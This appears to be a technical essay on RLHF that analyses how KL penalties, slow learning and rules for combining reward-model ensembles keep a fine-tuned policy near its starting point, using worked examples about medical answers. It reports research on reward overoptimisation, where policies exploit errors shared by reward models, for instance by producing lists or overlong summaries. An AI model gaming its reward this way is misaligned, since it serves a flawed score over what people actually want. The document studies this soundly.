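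If the reference policy favours the rejected response by 19 to 1, the loss must fall from 0.69 to 0.56 with beta at 0.1, or to 0.05 with beta at 1. Long responses are harder to learn because the probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, which are words or fragments of words. If a preferred response has 200 tokens, each 10 per cent less likely than its counterpart in the rejected one, then c is about 21, and the loss must fall to 0.12 even with beta at 0.1. Chen, Malladi and colleagues found that the pairs hardest to learn were much longer than the easy ones.

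They measured ranking accuracy, the share of pairs for which a model gives the preferred response at least as high a probability as the rejected one. Several popular models of the time, including Llama 2 7B Chat and Zephyr 7B DPO, scored below 60 per cent on common preference datasets. They also trained three models with DPO and tracked individual pairs. In the run they describe in detail, which used Pythia 2.8B, fewer than 10 per cent of the pairs that began in the wrong order had flipped by the time held-out loss was lowest. Training mostly widened the margin on pairs already in the right order.

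The penalty's optimum explains little of this failure. The researchers calculated that a perfectly trained Zephyr would rank 99 per cent of the pairs in one dataset correctly, taking the median over a range of betas, but the actual model scored 42 per cent. The 99 per cent may be too high, because the calculation assumes a very large difference in reward whenever all the raters agreed on a pair. Even so, the gap is wide enough to suggest that training stopped long before the policy reached the optimum. The reference policy limited these models mainly by making wrong rankings slow to correct.

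The researchers also tried a version of DPO that multiplies the reference term by a factor between 0 and 2. While a model stayed close to the reference policy, its ranking accuracy and the quality of its generated text, as judged by GPT-4, rose together. Once it had moved far away, accuracy kept rising but quality fell. A model can thus learn to rank two given texts correctly while becoming worse at writing its own. The researchers do not recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality. Their training runs used a single dataset and models of at most 7 billion parameters.

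SimPO, another method from 2024, leaves the reference policy out of the loss. In the version that Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) tested in *RL's Razor*, a pair is ranked correctly when its loss falls below 1.31, however wrong the starting model was about that pair. They did not count flipped rankings, but they found that on science questions, at the same accuracy, SimPO moved the model further from its starting point than methods that train on the model's own responses.

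### How strong the penalty is in practice

*Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner* (Ma, Pu and colleagues, 2026) shows a KL penalty holding back a model in ordinary reinforcement learning. The paper compares three ways of training a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on dialogue and on programming problems. With a KL penalty toward the starting model, the divergence soon stopped growing and the reward levelled off. With no constraint, the reward rose at first, then dropped suddenly as the model's output broke down. In the third method, the starting model corrected only the errors in each response, and the policy learned to reproduce the corrected version. Both the reward and the divergence then kept rising.

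The dialogue runs all used the same reward model, so disagreement between reward models cannot explain why the penalised run stalled. The third run scored higher, which shows that higher-scoring behaviour was possible. However, the corrected responses also helped the third run, so the penalty does not account for its whole advantage.

In *ARMOR*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested several values of beta. They trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model without a penalty until just before its scores on competition problems began to fall. They then continued training from that point, using the best version so far as the reference policy. Without a penalty, scores declined at once. With beta at 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1, the decline came later. With beta at 1.0, scores held steady but did not improve, which the researchers attribute to the penalty suppressing both harmful and useful changes.

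In this experiment, the penalty kept the model in place only when beta exceeded 0.1. Huang and colleagues note that the developers of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 used 0.001. These values do not carry over directly to the antibiotic example, because the training method divides rewards by their spread within each group of responses. The experiment also concerns inertia around a model that had already improved. When the researchers used the original model as the reference policy, performance quickly got worse.

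The penalty's effect also depends on the direction of the divergence. The usual penalty, reverse KL, averages over the new policy's responses, so it increases very little when the new policy drops responses that the reference policy sometimes gave. If the assistant stops answering the antibiotic question directly and refers everyone to a pharmacist, the divergence is only 0.05. If it switches entirely to the direct answer, the divergence is 3.0. Forward KL averages over the reference policy's responses instead, and it is infinite for any policy that drops one of them completely.

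Huang and colleagues measured the reverse and forward divergences after 100 further steps. Raising beta reduced the reverse divergence sharply but the forward divergence much more slowly. The penalised models still lost some of the reference policy's ways of solving problems, although they produced little that was unlikely under that policy. A KL penalty may therefore make the starting model's usual answer even more dominant, since it does little to preserve rare alternatives.

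### Moving the reference policy

A developer can keep the penalty but change the reference policy it measures distance from. Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up RL*, did this at NVIDIA in a long training run of a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model. They noticed that the KL term could dominate the loss as training went on, so that the policy changed less and less. They periodically replaced the reference policy with a recent copy of the model and restarted the optimiser.

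The formula for the optimum shows why a reset can help. If training reaches the optimum and the developer makes the result the new reference policy, a second round of training adds the lead in reward, divided by beta, to the log-odds again. With beta at 1 and a lead of 0.3 points, one round raises the probability of the direct answer about alcohol from 5 per cent to 6.6 per cent, and ten rounds raise it to 51 per cent. Any lead, however small, reverses the ranking if the developer resets the reference policy enough times.

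In the NVIDIA work, coding scores dropped sharply when the researchers extended the first run. After they reset the reference policy and kept the same settings, validation scores continued to improve. But each reset also restarted the optimiser, and some later resets came with new data or settings, so we can't tell from the gains exactly how much the old reference policy had held scores back.

It is surprising that the penalty could dominate, because beta was only 0.0001. The way *Scaling Up RL* estimates divergence may be part of the reason. For each generated token, the estimate includes the token's probability under the reference policy divided by its probability under the current policy. If those probabilities are one half and one in 10,000, the penalty for that token alone is about 0.5, on tasks where the reward for a correct answer is 1.

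The NVIDIA researchers still recommend a small penalty, because their model's responses lost variety early in training without one. They suggest that teams that argue for dropping the penalty have mostly worked with models that had no earlier fine-tuning.

Sheng, Bai and colleagues (2026) dropped the KL penalty in *Beyond Imitation*. They fine-tuned a robot navigation policy with beta at zero, and its success rate in unfamiliar homes rose from 52.0 to 58.7 per cent. They write that removing the penalty improved performance, but none of their ablation tables includes a run with the penalty, so the improvement could have come from the rest of the method. The levelling-off that Ma and colleagues observed is still the stronger evidence that a penalty can hold back learning, and their unconstrained run also shows why developers hesitate to remove it.

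### Inertia without a penalty

When beta is zero, the objective no longer includes the reference policy. In theory, the trained policy should then always produce the highest-scoring answer, even if its score is only slightly higher than the others. But training still begins with the starting model and runs for a limited number of steps, and several features of the process can keep the final policy close to that model.

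One is that a policy learns slowly about answers it rarely gives. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse an idealised policy with one adjustable number for each answer. When training follows the gradient of the average reward, the log-odds of A against B change at the rate

p(A) a(A) − p(B) a(B),

where p is an answer's current probability and a is its reward minus the average reward. If A and B are the only answers, this equals twice A's lead times p(A) × p(B). An answer that starts at 5 per cent therefore gains at about a fifth of the speed it would have at an even split, and one that starts at one in a thousand gains at 1/250 of that speed. Solving the equation shows that the rarer answer takes about forty times as long as the other to reach an even split, even if both have the same lead. Real networks share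 their weights between answers, so what a model learns from one prompt can speed up learning on another.

In practice, a policy may never sample the rare answer. Many recent projects use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which generates several responses to a prompt and compares each one's reward with the group's average. With 16 responses per prompt, as in most of the NVIDIA runs, an answer with a probability of 5 per cent has a 44 per cent chance of not appearing. For an answer with a probability of one in a thousand, the chance is 98 per cent. If all 16 responses refer the user to a pharmacist and receive the same score, the model learns nothing from that prompt about answering directly.

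Clipping slows learning further. GRPO and similar methods stop rewarding increases in a token's probability once it has risen by a set proportion since the model generated the current batch. If the limit is 20 per cent and a single token decides between the two answers, an answer with a probability of 5 per cent needs about 13 batches to reach 50 per cent, and one with a probability of 0.1 per cent needs about 35. The NVIDIA researchers raised the upper limit to 40 per cent to let unlikely tokens rise faster, which would cut the 13 batches to 7. Clipping doesn't limit the total change, because each new batch measures the limit from the current policy.

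A low learning rate has a similar effect. Chen, Razin and colleagues tested this with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to copy given answers. Models trained with a learning rate of 0.00001 kept more of their old abilities than models trained with a rate ten times higher, but performed worse on the new task even after more passes through the data. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* notes that developers rarely train models to convergence, so a model usually stays fairly close to its starting point even without a KL term.

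Rounding can also erase very small updates. Shenfeld and colleagues found that many weights did not change during reinforcement learning with bfloat16, a number format that stores only a few significant digits. With a more precise format, the weights did change but performance was identical, so rounding did not make behaviour any harder to change there.

The data can hold a policy in place too. In *The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Ni and colleagues (2025) discuss simulated robots that learn first from recorded data and then from their own experience. Some methods penalise actions that are missing from the data. Since the starting policy and its successors collected that data, the penalty keeps the policy near the region the starting policy visited, even without a stored copy of that policy. This effect depends on the penalty. When Chen, Razin and colleagues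 trained language models by supervised fine-tuning on correct responses from the starting model, the models still lost much of their ability on other tasks.

### Training with beta at zero that ends near its start

Shenfeld and colleagues measured how far models move without a penalty. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, using either supervised fine-tuning or GRPO with no KL term and a reward only for correct answers. The GRPO models improved on the new tasks while their scores on older benchmarks hardly changed, and they reached a given accuracy with much less divergence from the starting model than the supervised models did. A simpler method that trained only on the model's own correct responses gave similar results. The researchers attribute the small divergence to on-policy training, which uses responses that the current policy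 generates.

Under certain conditions, on-policy training with a right-or-wrong reward provably converges to the fully correct policy closest to the starting one. Suppose a model gives one correct answer 60 per cent of the time, a different correct answer 5 per cent of the time, and wrong answers otherwise. The closest fully correct policy gives the two correct answers about 92 and 8 per cent of the time, which keeps their original ratio of 12 to 1.

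The equation from Sinha and colleagues predicts an even smaller share for the rarer answer. Both correct answers beat the average reward by the same amount, but the common one gains faster because it has the higher probability, so the odds grow beyond 12 to 1. The two results differ because Shenfeld and colleagues treat each update as an exact reweighting of the policy's responses, while Sinha and colleagues follow small gradient steps. In both cases, an answer that starts out rare stays rare among equally good ones, even with no penalty and no disagreement about rewards.

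Chen, Razin and colleagues compared GRPO with beta at 0.05 and at zero, on Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters. The two settings produced similar gains on the new task and similar losses on other tasks, except when Llama models learned to follow instructions, so a penalty of that size was not the main reason the models kept their old abilities. The researchers also report that divergence from the starting model did not always predict forgetting, so a model that keeps its old skills may still have changed its behaviour considerably.

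In both studies, the models learned the tasks they were rewarded for. The results are good evidence that on-policy training leaves other behaviour largely unchanged, but weaker evidence that it would stop a model from switching to an answer with a clearly higher score. A model is more likely to keep its original answer if it rarely produces the better one at the start of training or if the run is short.

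## When does optimising the worst score in an ensemble hold a policy in place?

Only a penalty or slow learning can keep a policy near its starting point when training uses one reward model. Disagreement among several reward models can also keep it there, but only if training combines their scores in particular ways. The best-known methods reduce the scores to one number per response, which constrains the policy no more than a single reward model's score would.

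### Three ways to combine scores

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, wanted to prevent overoptimisation, in which a policy's score under the learned reward model keeps rising while its responses get worse. They compared three rules for giving a response y one score from the k members of an ensemble:

- mean: (1/k) Σ r_i(y), the average of the members' scores
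- worst-case optimisation: min_i r_i(y), the lowest score that any member gives
- uncertainty-weighted optimisation: the mean minus λ times the variance of the members' scores, where λ is a coefficient the developer chooses

The researchers used a 7-billion-parameter reward model instead of human judges to label pairs of responses, then trained much smaller reward models on these labels. In some runs they made a quarter of the labels wrong, to imitate disagreement between human raters. The five members of each ensemble started from the same pretrained model and had the same training data, and differed only in their random seeds. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters.

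The researchers first tried best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses and returns the one with the highest score. With n as high as 12,500, all three rules beat the average single reward model, by about 30 per cent with correct labels and 75 per cent with noisy ones. With noisy labels the mean rule still overoptimised, because one member that scores a bad response far too high can raise the average.

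In reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, the worst-case and uncertainty-weighted rules reduced overoptimisation but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 eliminated it with no noticeable loss of quality. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which made the final policy clearly worse. In these runs, the heavy penalty held the policy back, while worst-case optimisation let it improve.

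### Errors that members share

Worst-case optimisation can block a bad response only if at least one ensemble member gives it a low score. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested how often this fails. They pretrained five versions of the T5 language model from different random seeds and fine-tuned each five times, which gave 25 reward models per task and model size. These were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data, yet two from different pretraining runs disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 responses was best. Reinforcement learning widened such disagreements, especially when the KL penalty was small.

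Ensembles whose members came from different pretraining runs did best. On a summarisation task with the largest reward models, a best-of-64 summary beat the starting model's summary 90 per cent of the time when chosen by the ensemble's mean score, 88 per cent when chosen by its minimum score, and 85 per cent when chosen by a single reward model. The minimum slightly outperformed the mean only with the smallest models, and the researchers judged it inferior overall.

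But all the ensemble's members shared some errors. Lists made up about 8 per cent of responses in the human-rated dialogue data, but about half of the policy's responses after training against an ensemble. Summaries doubled in length on one task, and on another, which rewarded factual accuracy, they became short and left out numbers. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles underestimate uncertainty far from their training data, where every member may extrapolate in the same wrong direction. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) likewise notes that different seeds or models do not guarantee different errors once a policy optimises against them.

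So a policy that moves under a worst-case rule may be following a mistake that all the ensemble's members share. Disagreement within an ensemble also doesn't always reflect disagreement between people. The members in both studies learned from the same ratings, so their differences came from chance in training. An ensemble can represent a dispute between groups of raters only if its members learned from different groups' ratings, as in the painkiller example.

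### Where training takes the minimum

Suppose the assistant's three reward models, which learned from patients, nurses and doctors, score its two answers about painkillers as follows. The numbers are invented, and the calculations from them do not come from any of the papers.

| Reward model | Referral to a pharmacist | Direct answer | Lead of the direct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 0.1 | 0.5 | +0.4 |
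| Nurses | 0.3 | 0.6 | +0.3 |
| Doctors | 0.6 | 0.4 | −0.2 |
| Lowest score | 0.1 | 0.4 | +0.3 |

Worst-case optimisation, as Coste and colleagues define it, uses only the bottom row. The direct answer wins by 0.3, even though the doctors' model scores it lower than the referral. As with maxmin choice in the lottery example, every response gets a single number, so there is no preference gap. If we add a bonus to the referral in every model, the choice reverses once the bonus exceeds 0.3.

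Training could instead calculate each member's average score for the whole policy and then maximise the lowest average. If the assistant answers directly with probability p, its average is 0.1 + 0.4p under the patients' model and 0.6 − 0.2p under the doctors'. The lower of these is highest when the two are equal, at p = 5/6. The nurses' average is higher than both there. The best policy therefore gives five direct answers for every referral, and its lowest average, 0.43, is higher than either answer achieves alone.

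Small sweetenings do not change this mixture. A bonus of 0.1 for the direct answer in every model raises all three averages by the same amount at any given p, so the patients' and doctors' averages still meet at 5/6. The policy changes only when the bonus exceeds 0.2 and the doctors' model also favours the direct answer. Because the choice probabilities stay constant over a range of sweetening (a flat stretch), the assistant appears to have a preference gap by the stochastic definition. But it has not kept its status quo, since it would arrive at the same mixture from any starting point.

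Another option is to maximise the smallest gain over the reference policy. If the reference policy answers directly 10 per cent of the time, raising that share to p gains 0.4 × (p − 0.1) under the patients' model but loses 0.2 × (p − 0.1) under the doctors'. Lowering the share causes a loss under the patients' model. Any change therefore makes the smallest gain negative, so the best policy is the reference policy itself, whose gain is zero in all three models.

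The table below shows how often the best policy answers directly under each rule, assuming there is no KL penalty and training finds the best policy.

| What training does | Reference at 10% | Reference at 70% | Reference at 10%, bonus of 0.1 for the direct answer | Reference at 10%, bonus of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises the mean score | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Maximises the lowest score of each response | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
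| Maximises the lowest average score | 83% | 83% | 83% | 100% |
| Minimises the largest regret | 67% | 67% | 83% | 100% |
| Maximises the smallest gain over the reference | 10% | 70% | 10% | 100% |

Only the last rule keeps the policy at its starting point. Its flat stretch is 0.6 wide, the same width as the preference gap under the unanimity rule.

Regret in this row means the shortfall from the best policy for each reward model, not the regret people feel about a lost lottery ticket. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) proposes regret because the worst-case value is not always the right benchmark. In the example, minimising regret also gives a mixture, but the mixture shifts with every small bonus, so it would fail the sweetening test for a gap.

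Newer methods for handling uncertain rewards do not necessarily produce gaps either. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) replaces the single score with a probability distribution over scores, and reduces this to one effective reward for ordinary training with a KL penalty. The effective reward still ranks every response, however conservative it is.

### Relative pessimism

The rule in the table's last row is relative pessimism. In *Adversarially Trained Actor Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2022) explain why it is safe. In offline reinforcement learning, a policy learns from a fixed record of past decisions, such as the treatments doctors gave in a hospital. The policy that made those decisions is called the behaviour policy. The record contains little evidence about decisions that nobody made, so many critics (functions that estimate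 the long-run value of an action) fit it about equally well.

For each candidate policy, the method looks for a critic that roughly fits the record and makes the candidate look as bad as possible compared with the behaviour policy. With f as the critic, the estimated gain is

L(π, f) = E[ f(s, π) − f(s, a) ],

where the average runs over recorded situations s and recorded actions a, and f(s, π) is the average value of the actions that the candidate would take. If the candidate is the behaviour policy, the two terms have the same average whatever the critic, so the gain is exactly zero. No critic can make a policy look worse than itself.

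If the true critic is among those the method considers, the worst-case gain cannot exceed the true gain, apart from a positive scaling factor. The behaviour policy is available and has a worst-case gain of zero, so the policy the method chooses has a worst-case gain of at least zero, and therefore a true gain of at least zero. This guarantee assumes that the set of critics can represent the true value of every candidate policy, and it does not account for errors from limited data.

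Absolute pessimism, which maximises a pessimistic estimate of the policy's own value, does not have this fixed point. In the painkiller example, maximising the lowest average score raises the assistant's share of direct answers from 10 to 83 per cent, whereas relative pessimism would have left the policy unchanged. The assistant's average score under the doctors' model falls from 0.58 to 0.43, so training has made it worse if that model is correct.

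Cheng and colleagues tested relative and absolute pessimism on simulated control tasks, varying how closely the critic had to fit the recorded data. In one task, relative pessimism outperformed the behaviour policy for coefficients from 0.01 to 10, while absolute pessimism did so only in a narrow range. When the coefficient is zero, the critic need not fit the recorded rewards. If the set of critics is also very large, the method does little more than imitate the behaviour policy.

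Fisch, Eisenstein and colleagues (2024) applied relative pessimism to language models in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*. Their objective is the smallest gain over the reference policy across a set of reward models, minus the usual KL penalty. They warn that too varied a set forces the policy to stay nearly identical to the reference, because almost any change will score worse under some reward model. They treat this as a defect to avoid by keeping the set small, though a developer would want it if every reward model represented a group with a veto.

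The objective averages over prompts before it takes the minimum, so a gain on one prompt can offset a loss on another. Suppose the developer could also improve the assistant's answers to an equally common question about sleeping tablets, adding 0.5 to the doctors' and nurses' scores but only 0.1 to the patients'. The smallest total gain is then highest if the assistant also raises its rate of direct answers about painkillers from 10 to 77 per cent. The total score from the doctors' model still rises, although its score for the painkiller answers falls. A veto on each question requires taking the minimum separately for each prompt.

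The version that Fisch and colleagues train has a further problem. They state that the best policy under their objective is whichever of the members' own best policies is closest to the reference. The proof exchanges the order of a maximum and a minimum, which is valid when the set includes every weighted average of its members but can fail for a short list of separate models. In the painkiller example with beta at 0.5, the members' own best policies give the direct answer about 20, 17 and 7 per cent of the time. By their theorem, the best policy would be the 7 per cent one, which suits only the doctors' model, but the objective is highest at the reference policy's 10 per cent. Including the averages fixes this, because a mix of one-third patients' model and two-thirds doctors' model scores both answers at 0.43, so its best policy is the reference.

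The training loss they derive from the theorem matches the policy to whichever member is easiest to match on each batch, and adds a pull toward the reference. A policy trained this way can follow one member where the members disagree. This may have helped in their experiment, which used summaries and reward models with different length biases. When the training data favoured short summaries, the ensemble version generally did best, and its policy often matched members with the opposite bias. The policy improved considerably on its starting point, so pessimism did not keep it at the reference in that experiment. They tested only one dataset and one kind of bias.

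### Centring the scores

Reward models that learn from comparisons have no natural zero. The usual training method assumes the probability that a person prefers one response to another depends only on the difference between the two scores. Adding the same constant to the score of every response to a prompt leaves these differences unchanged, so the data cannot determine the constant, and two ensemble members trained on the same comparisons may learn different ones. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that this makes the minimum score across members meaningless.

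If we subtract 1 from both scores from the doctors' model, it still scores the referral 0.2 higher than the direct answer and predicts the same ratings as before. But its scores are now the lowest for both answers, so the referral has the higher minimum score, whereas before the subtraction the direct answer's minimum was higher by 0.3. A developer who takes the minimum of raw scores could get either result from the same ratings.

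The remedy is to measure each member's scores from a common baseline, but the choice of baseline can change which answer wins. Suppose the reference policy usually gives the referral, and we subtract each member's score for the referral from all its scores. The referral then scores 0 in every model, and the direct answer scores 0.4, 0.3 and −0.2. The minimum is 0 for the referral and −0.2 for the direct answer, so the referral wins. If the reference policy had usually answered directly, the same procedure would give the direct answer a minimum of 0 and the referral a minimum of −0.4, so the direct answer would win. In both cases, taking the minimum favours the reference policy's usual answer.

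This rule differs slightly from maximising the smallest gain of the whole policy. Without a KL penalty, it would turn an assistant that refers nine people in ten into one that refers everybody. Subtracting the reference policy's average score instead of its usual answer's score doesn't solve this. If the reference policy splits evenly between the two answers, each ensemble member's baseline is halfway between its scores for them. The minimum after subtraction is then −0.2 for the referral and −0.1 for the direct answer, so the policy moves to the direct answer.

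Published methods use several baselines. Coste and colleagues take the minimum of the members' outputs and mention no adjustment for each prompt. Their members share data and a pretrained model, which may keep the constants similar, but the method doesn't ensure this. Eisenstein and colleagues add a small term to the reward model's training loss that pulls the two scores in each rated pair toward a sum of zero. This puts the members on roughly the same scale but doesn't treat the starting policy specially. In the example, it has the same effect as the even split. The direct answer wins because the largest lead any member gives the referral is 0.2, while the largest lead any member gives the direct answer is 0.4.

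In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) train several DPO policies on separate parts of a preference dataset and treat each policy's implied rewards as one ensemble member's scores. In their main derivation, they centre these scores on the average response in the data before taking the minimum. That average is the status quo only if the starting model wrote the responses, but in their experiments a range of other models wrote them, including GPT-4.

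With two or three members, their method produced models that had clearly moved away from the starting model, beating it in 76 per cent of comparisons for Llama and 87 per cent for Mistral, ahead of two other cautious versions of DPO. But members trained on different parts of one dataset may disagree much less than members trained on data from different groups of people. Sampling from the combined policy takes longer when the members put little probability on a common answer, and Barla and colleagues suggest that a model could then reply that it does not know. This would be a form of deferral, like that of the shopper who buys no insurance because she cannot rank the plans.

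Of these four methods, only Fisch and colleagues' objective measures each ensemble member's gain relative to the reference policy. GRPO also centres rewards, by subtracting the group's average, but doing this after taking the minimum across the ensemble doesn't create a status quo rule. Each response then has a single score, and subtracting the same number from every score leaves their order unchanged.

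### Updates that must help every objective

Some methods look for a change to the model that improves all of the scores instead of combining them. Researchers call a policy Pareto optimal if no other policy does better on one objective without doing worse on another. This is hard to check for a neural network, so they usually settle for Pareto stationarity, which means that no small change to the model's parameters would raise every objective at once.

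*Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) builds on an older algorithm that finds such changes. Each objective's gradient is the direction in parameter space that raises that objective fastest. The algorithm computes the shortest weighted average of these gradients, using nonnegative weights that sum to one. If this average is not zero, a small step along it improves every objective. If it is zero, the model is Pareto stationary and the update is zero.

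Suppose a single adjustable number controls how often the assistant answers directly. The three gradients are then proportional to the leads of 0.4, 0.3 and −0.2. Giving the patients' model a weight of one-third and the doctors' model two-thirds makes their weighted average zero. This is true whatever mixture of the two answers the assistant starts with, so it never changes. A bonus of more than 0.2 for the direct answer makes all three gradients positive, and the assistant begins to change.

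An objective can also stop the update by scoring both answers the same. If the doctors' model did this, its gradient would be zero, and giving it all the weight would make the average gradient zero. The assistant would not change, although no member scored the referral higher. Any bonus for the direct answer, however small, would start to change the assistant, so sweetening can distinguish a member with equal scores from a real conflict between members.

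In practice, a large model rarely starts out stationary. It has billions of parameters, and its objectives are averages over many prompts, so some change usually improves them all. Li and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model for helpfulness and harmlessness. On one dataset, training for helpfulness alone raised that score from 2.3 to 9.5 but cut harmlessness from 1.8 to −11.8, so the two conflict when pushed far enough. The older algorithm still raised both, to 7.3 and 5.9. Their own version, which rescales the gradients so that an objective with a small gradient does not dominate the update, raised them to 7.5 and 7.9. Rescaling does not change which models are stationary. Li and colleagues also offer a version with fixed weights for a user's priorities, which can sacrifice one objective for another.

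In *Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models*, He and Maghsudi (2025) reduce the computation this approach requires by combining advantages instead of gradients. A response's advantage is its score minus the policy's expected score. They prove that the weighted average closest to zero is zero if the advantages differ in sign, and is the smallest advantage if all are positive. In the painkiller example, the direct answer's advantages over the starting policy's average are 0.36, 0.27 and −0.18, so the combined advantage is zero and training does not change its probability. The method also sets negative advantages to zero, so training reinforces only responses that do better than expected on every objective.

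This resembles the unanimity rule, but its status quo is the current policy, which changes during training. Relative pessimism compares every candidate with the same frozen reference, so it may undo part of a member's earlier gain as long as that member's score stays above its starting value. In tests on GPT-2, He and Maghsudi's method did better than a fixed weighted sum on both positive sentiment and response length, so conflict did not stop learning there either.

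Threshold constraints give developers more control over what counts as an acceptable loss. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (Agnihotri, 2025) describes a method called Multi-Objective Preference Optimization, which maximises one main objective while keeping the others above adjustable thresholds. Suppose the developer maximises the patients' score and requires the doctors' average to stay at or above 0.58, its value under the reference policy. Any increase in direct answers would break the constraint, so the assistant keeps giving them 10 per cent of the time. With a threshold of 0.5, it would move to 50 per cent.

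Sweetening gives a different result here if the developer does not update the threshold. A bonus of 0.1 for the direct answer reduces how much each extra direct answer lowers the score under the doctors' model, so the assistant can give 20 per cent direct answers before the average falls to 0.58. The flat stretch returns only if the developer recalculates the reference policy's score with the bonus included, which raises the threshold to 0.59.

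## Can the two causes be told apart in principle?

With only two reward models and two possible answers, we can work out exactly what each training rule does with a KL penalty. The derivation is new, though several parts of it match published theorems.

Suppose again that users ask about drinking alcohol while taking an antibiotic, and the model can either answer directly (A) or refer them to a pharmacist (B). The reference policy gives A with probability q, so its log-odds for A are L = ln(q/(1 − q)). If q is 5 per cent, L is −2.94. The developer trains against two reward models and adds a sweetening of s to A's reward in both.

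| Reward model | Score of A | Score of B | Lead of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1 + s | 0 | 1 + s |
| Doctors | s | 1 | s − 1 |

The patients' model ranks A higher if s is above −1, but the doctors' model does so only if s is above 1. Between those values the two models disagree, so the unanimity rule gives a preference gap 2 points wide. Let p be the probability that the trained policy outputs A, assuming training finds the best policy. The question is how p changes as s crosses the gap.

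### Rules that give each answer one score

If there is only one reward model and A leads by D before the bonus s is added, the trained policy's log-odds are L + (D + s)/β. This is a straight line in s, so every bonus has some effect, but a heavy penalty can make the line look flat. With β at 10 and D at zero, moving s from −1 to 1 raises p only from 4.5 to 5.5 per cent.

If training takes the minimum of the raw scores, A gets s from the doctors' model and B gets 0 from the patients' model. The log-odds are L + s/β, as if a single reward model had scored the two answers equally, because each reward model lowers a different answer's score by one point and the two reductions cancel.

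If training first centres the scores on B, both models give B a 0, while one gives A a score of 1 + s and the other gives it s − 1. The minimum for A is s − 1, so the log-odds are L + (s − 1)/β. The line still has no flat stretch, but it has moved by one point.

We can also write these log-odds as (L − 1/β) + s/β. A neutral reward model would produce the same policy if the reference policy's log-odds were L − 1/β. With β at 0.1, that reference policy would answer directly about once in 420,000 responses instead of once in 20. Disagreement therefore has the same effect on the fine-tuned policy as a reference policy that is much less likely to answer directly.

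We can separate the two causes by training at several values of β. The answers become equally likely at a bonus of 1 − βL, which is 1.29 when β is 0.1 and 3.94 when β is 1. The plot of this bonus against β is a straight line whose intercept is 1, the doctors' margin against A, and whose slope is 2.94, which comes from the reference policy.

The intercept doesn't prove that anyone disagreed, because a single reward model in which A's score is lower by 1 gives the same line. To rule out a single reward model, the developer could start from a model that usually answers directly and centre the scores on A. The patients' model would then determine the minimum, and the intercept would become −1, whereas with a single reward model it would still be 1.

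### Rules that average over the policy first

*MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) proposes training a model to maximise the average score of the lowest-scoring group, with a KL penalty, when groups of people have different preferences. The idea comes from the egalitarian rule in social choice theory, under which society should maximise the utility of whoever has least.

In the example, the patients' average is p(1 + s) and the doctors' is ps + 1 − p. When p is below one half, the patients' average is the lower one, and raising p increases it at the rate s + 1. When p is above one half, the doctors' average is lower and changes at the rate s − 1. The KL penalty grows at the rate β(ln(p/(1 − p)) − L), which is −βL at an even split. The policy therefore stops at p = 1/2 if s + 1 + βL is at least zero and s − 1 + βL is at most zero, or in short if

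|s + βL| ≤ 1.

This flat stretch is 2 points wide, the same as the preference gap, and is centred at −βL, so we can infer the disagreement from its width and the reference policy from its position. With q at 5 per cent and β at 0.1, it runs from −0.71 to 1.29. If the reference policy answered directly 95 per cent of the time, it would run from −1.29 to 0.71.

Increasing the penalty weight β shifts the range of bonuses over which p stays constant, but doesn't narrow it. When β is 1, the range runs from 1.94 to 3.94. It therefore excludes the assistant with no bonus, which answers directly 12.5 per cent of the time. Someone who tested only small bonuses would see p change each time and would miss the gap.

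Wang, Gui and colleagues (2025) prove in *MPO* that the best policy under this rule has the same form as one trained on a fixed weighted average of the reward models, which is why one trained policy would not reveal the rule. In the example, with β at 0.1 and no sweetening, the patients' model has a weight of 0.65, and the weighted average puts A ahead by 0.29, just enough to offset the reference policy. A single reward model with that lead would give the same even split. A bonus of 0.1 distinguishes the two cases, because under the rule the patients' weight falls to 0.60 and the split stays even, whereas the single-model policy moves to 73 per cent.

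Wang and colleagues prove this for normalised scores, though the same argument works for raw ones. They normalise each reward model's scores by subtracting the best penalised value a policy could reach under that model alone. Training then minimises the largest shortfall from those values, which is a form of regret. This removes the flat stretch. In the example, p is 35 per cent without sweetening and 40 per cent with a bonus of 0.1.

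Relative pessimism compares the new policy with the reference policy under each reward model. The gains are (p − q)(1 + s) for the patients and (p − q)(s − 1) for the doctors, and the smaller of them is

(p − q)s − |p − q|.

Raising p above q increases this only if s > 1, and lowering p below q increases it only if s < −1. The KL penalty has zero slope at p = q, so it doesn't affect whether a small first step helps. The policy therefore stays at q when |s| ≤ 1, for any β.

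Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, proposed a rule of this kind for improving an existing policy when the only available simulator is inaccurate. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding*, solve the case of two options without a KL penalty. Their data come from programmes such as job training, where unrecorded differences between people leave a range of possible effects. They prove that the best rule keeps the existing decision whenever that range includes zero. In the example, A's possible lead ranges from s − 1 to s + 1, which includes zero exactly when |s| is at most 1.

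One formula covers both of the averaging rules. Suppose training measures gains from a baseline policy with log-odds M, and KL divergence from a reference policy with log-odds L. The trained policy then copies the baseline while

|s + β(L − M)| ≤ 1.

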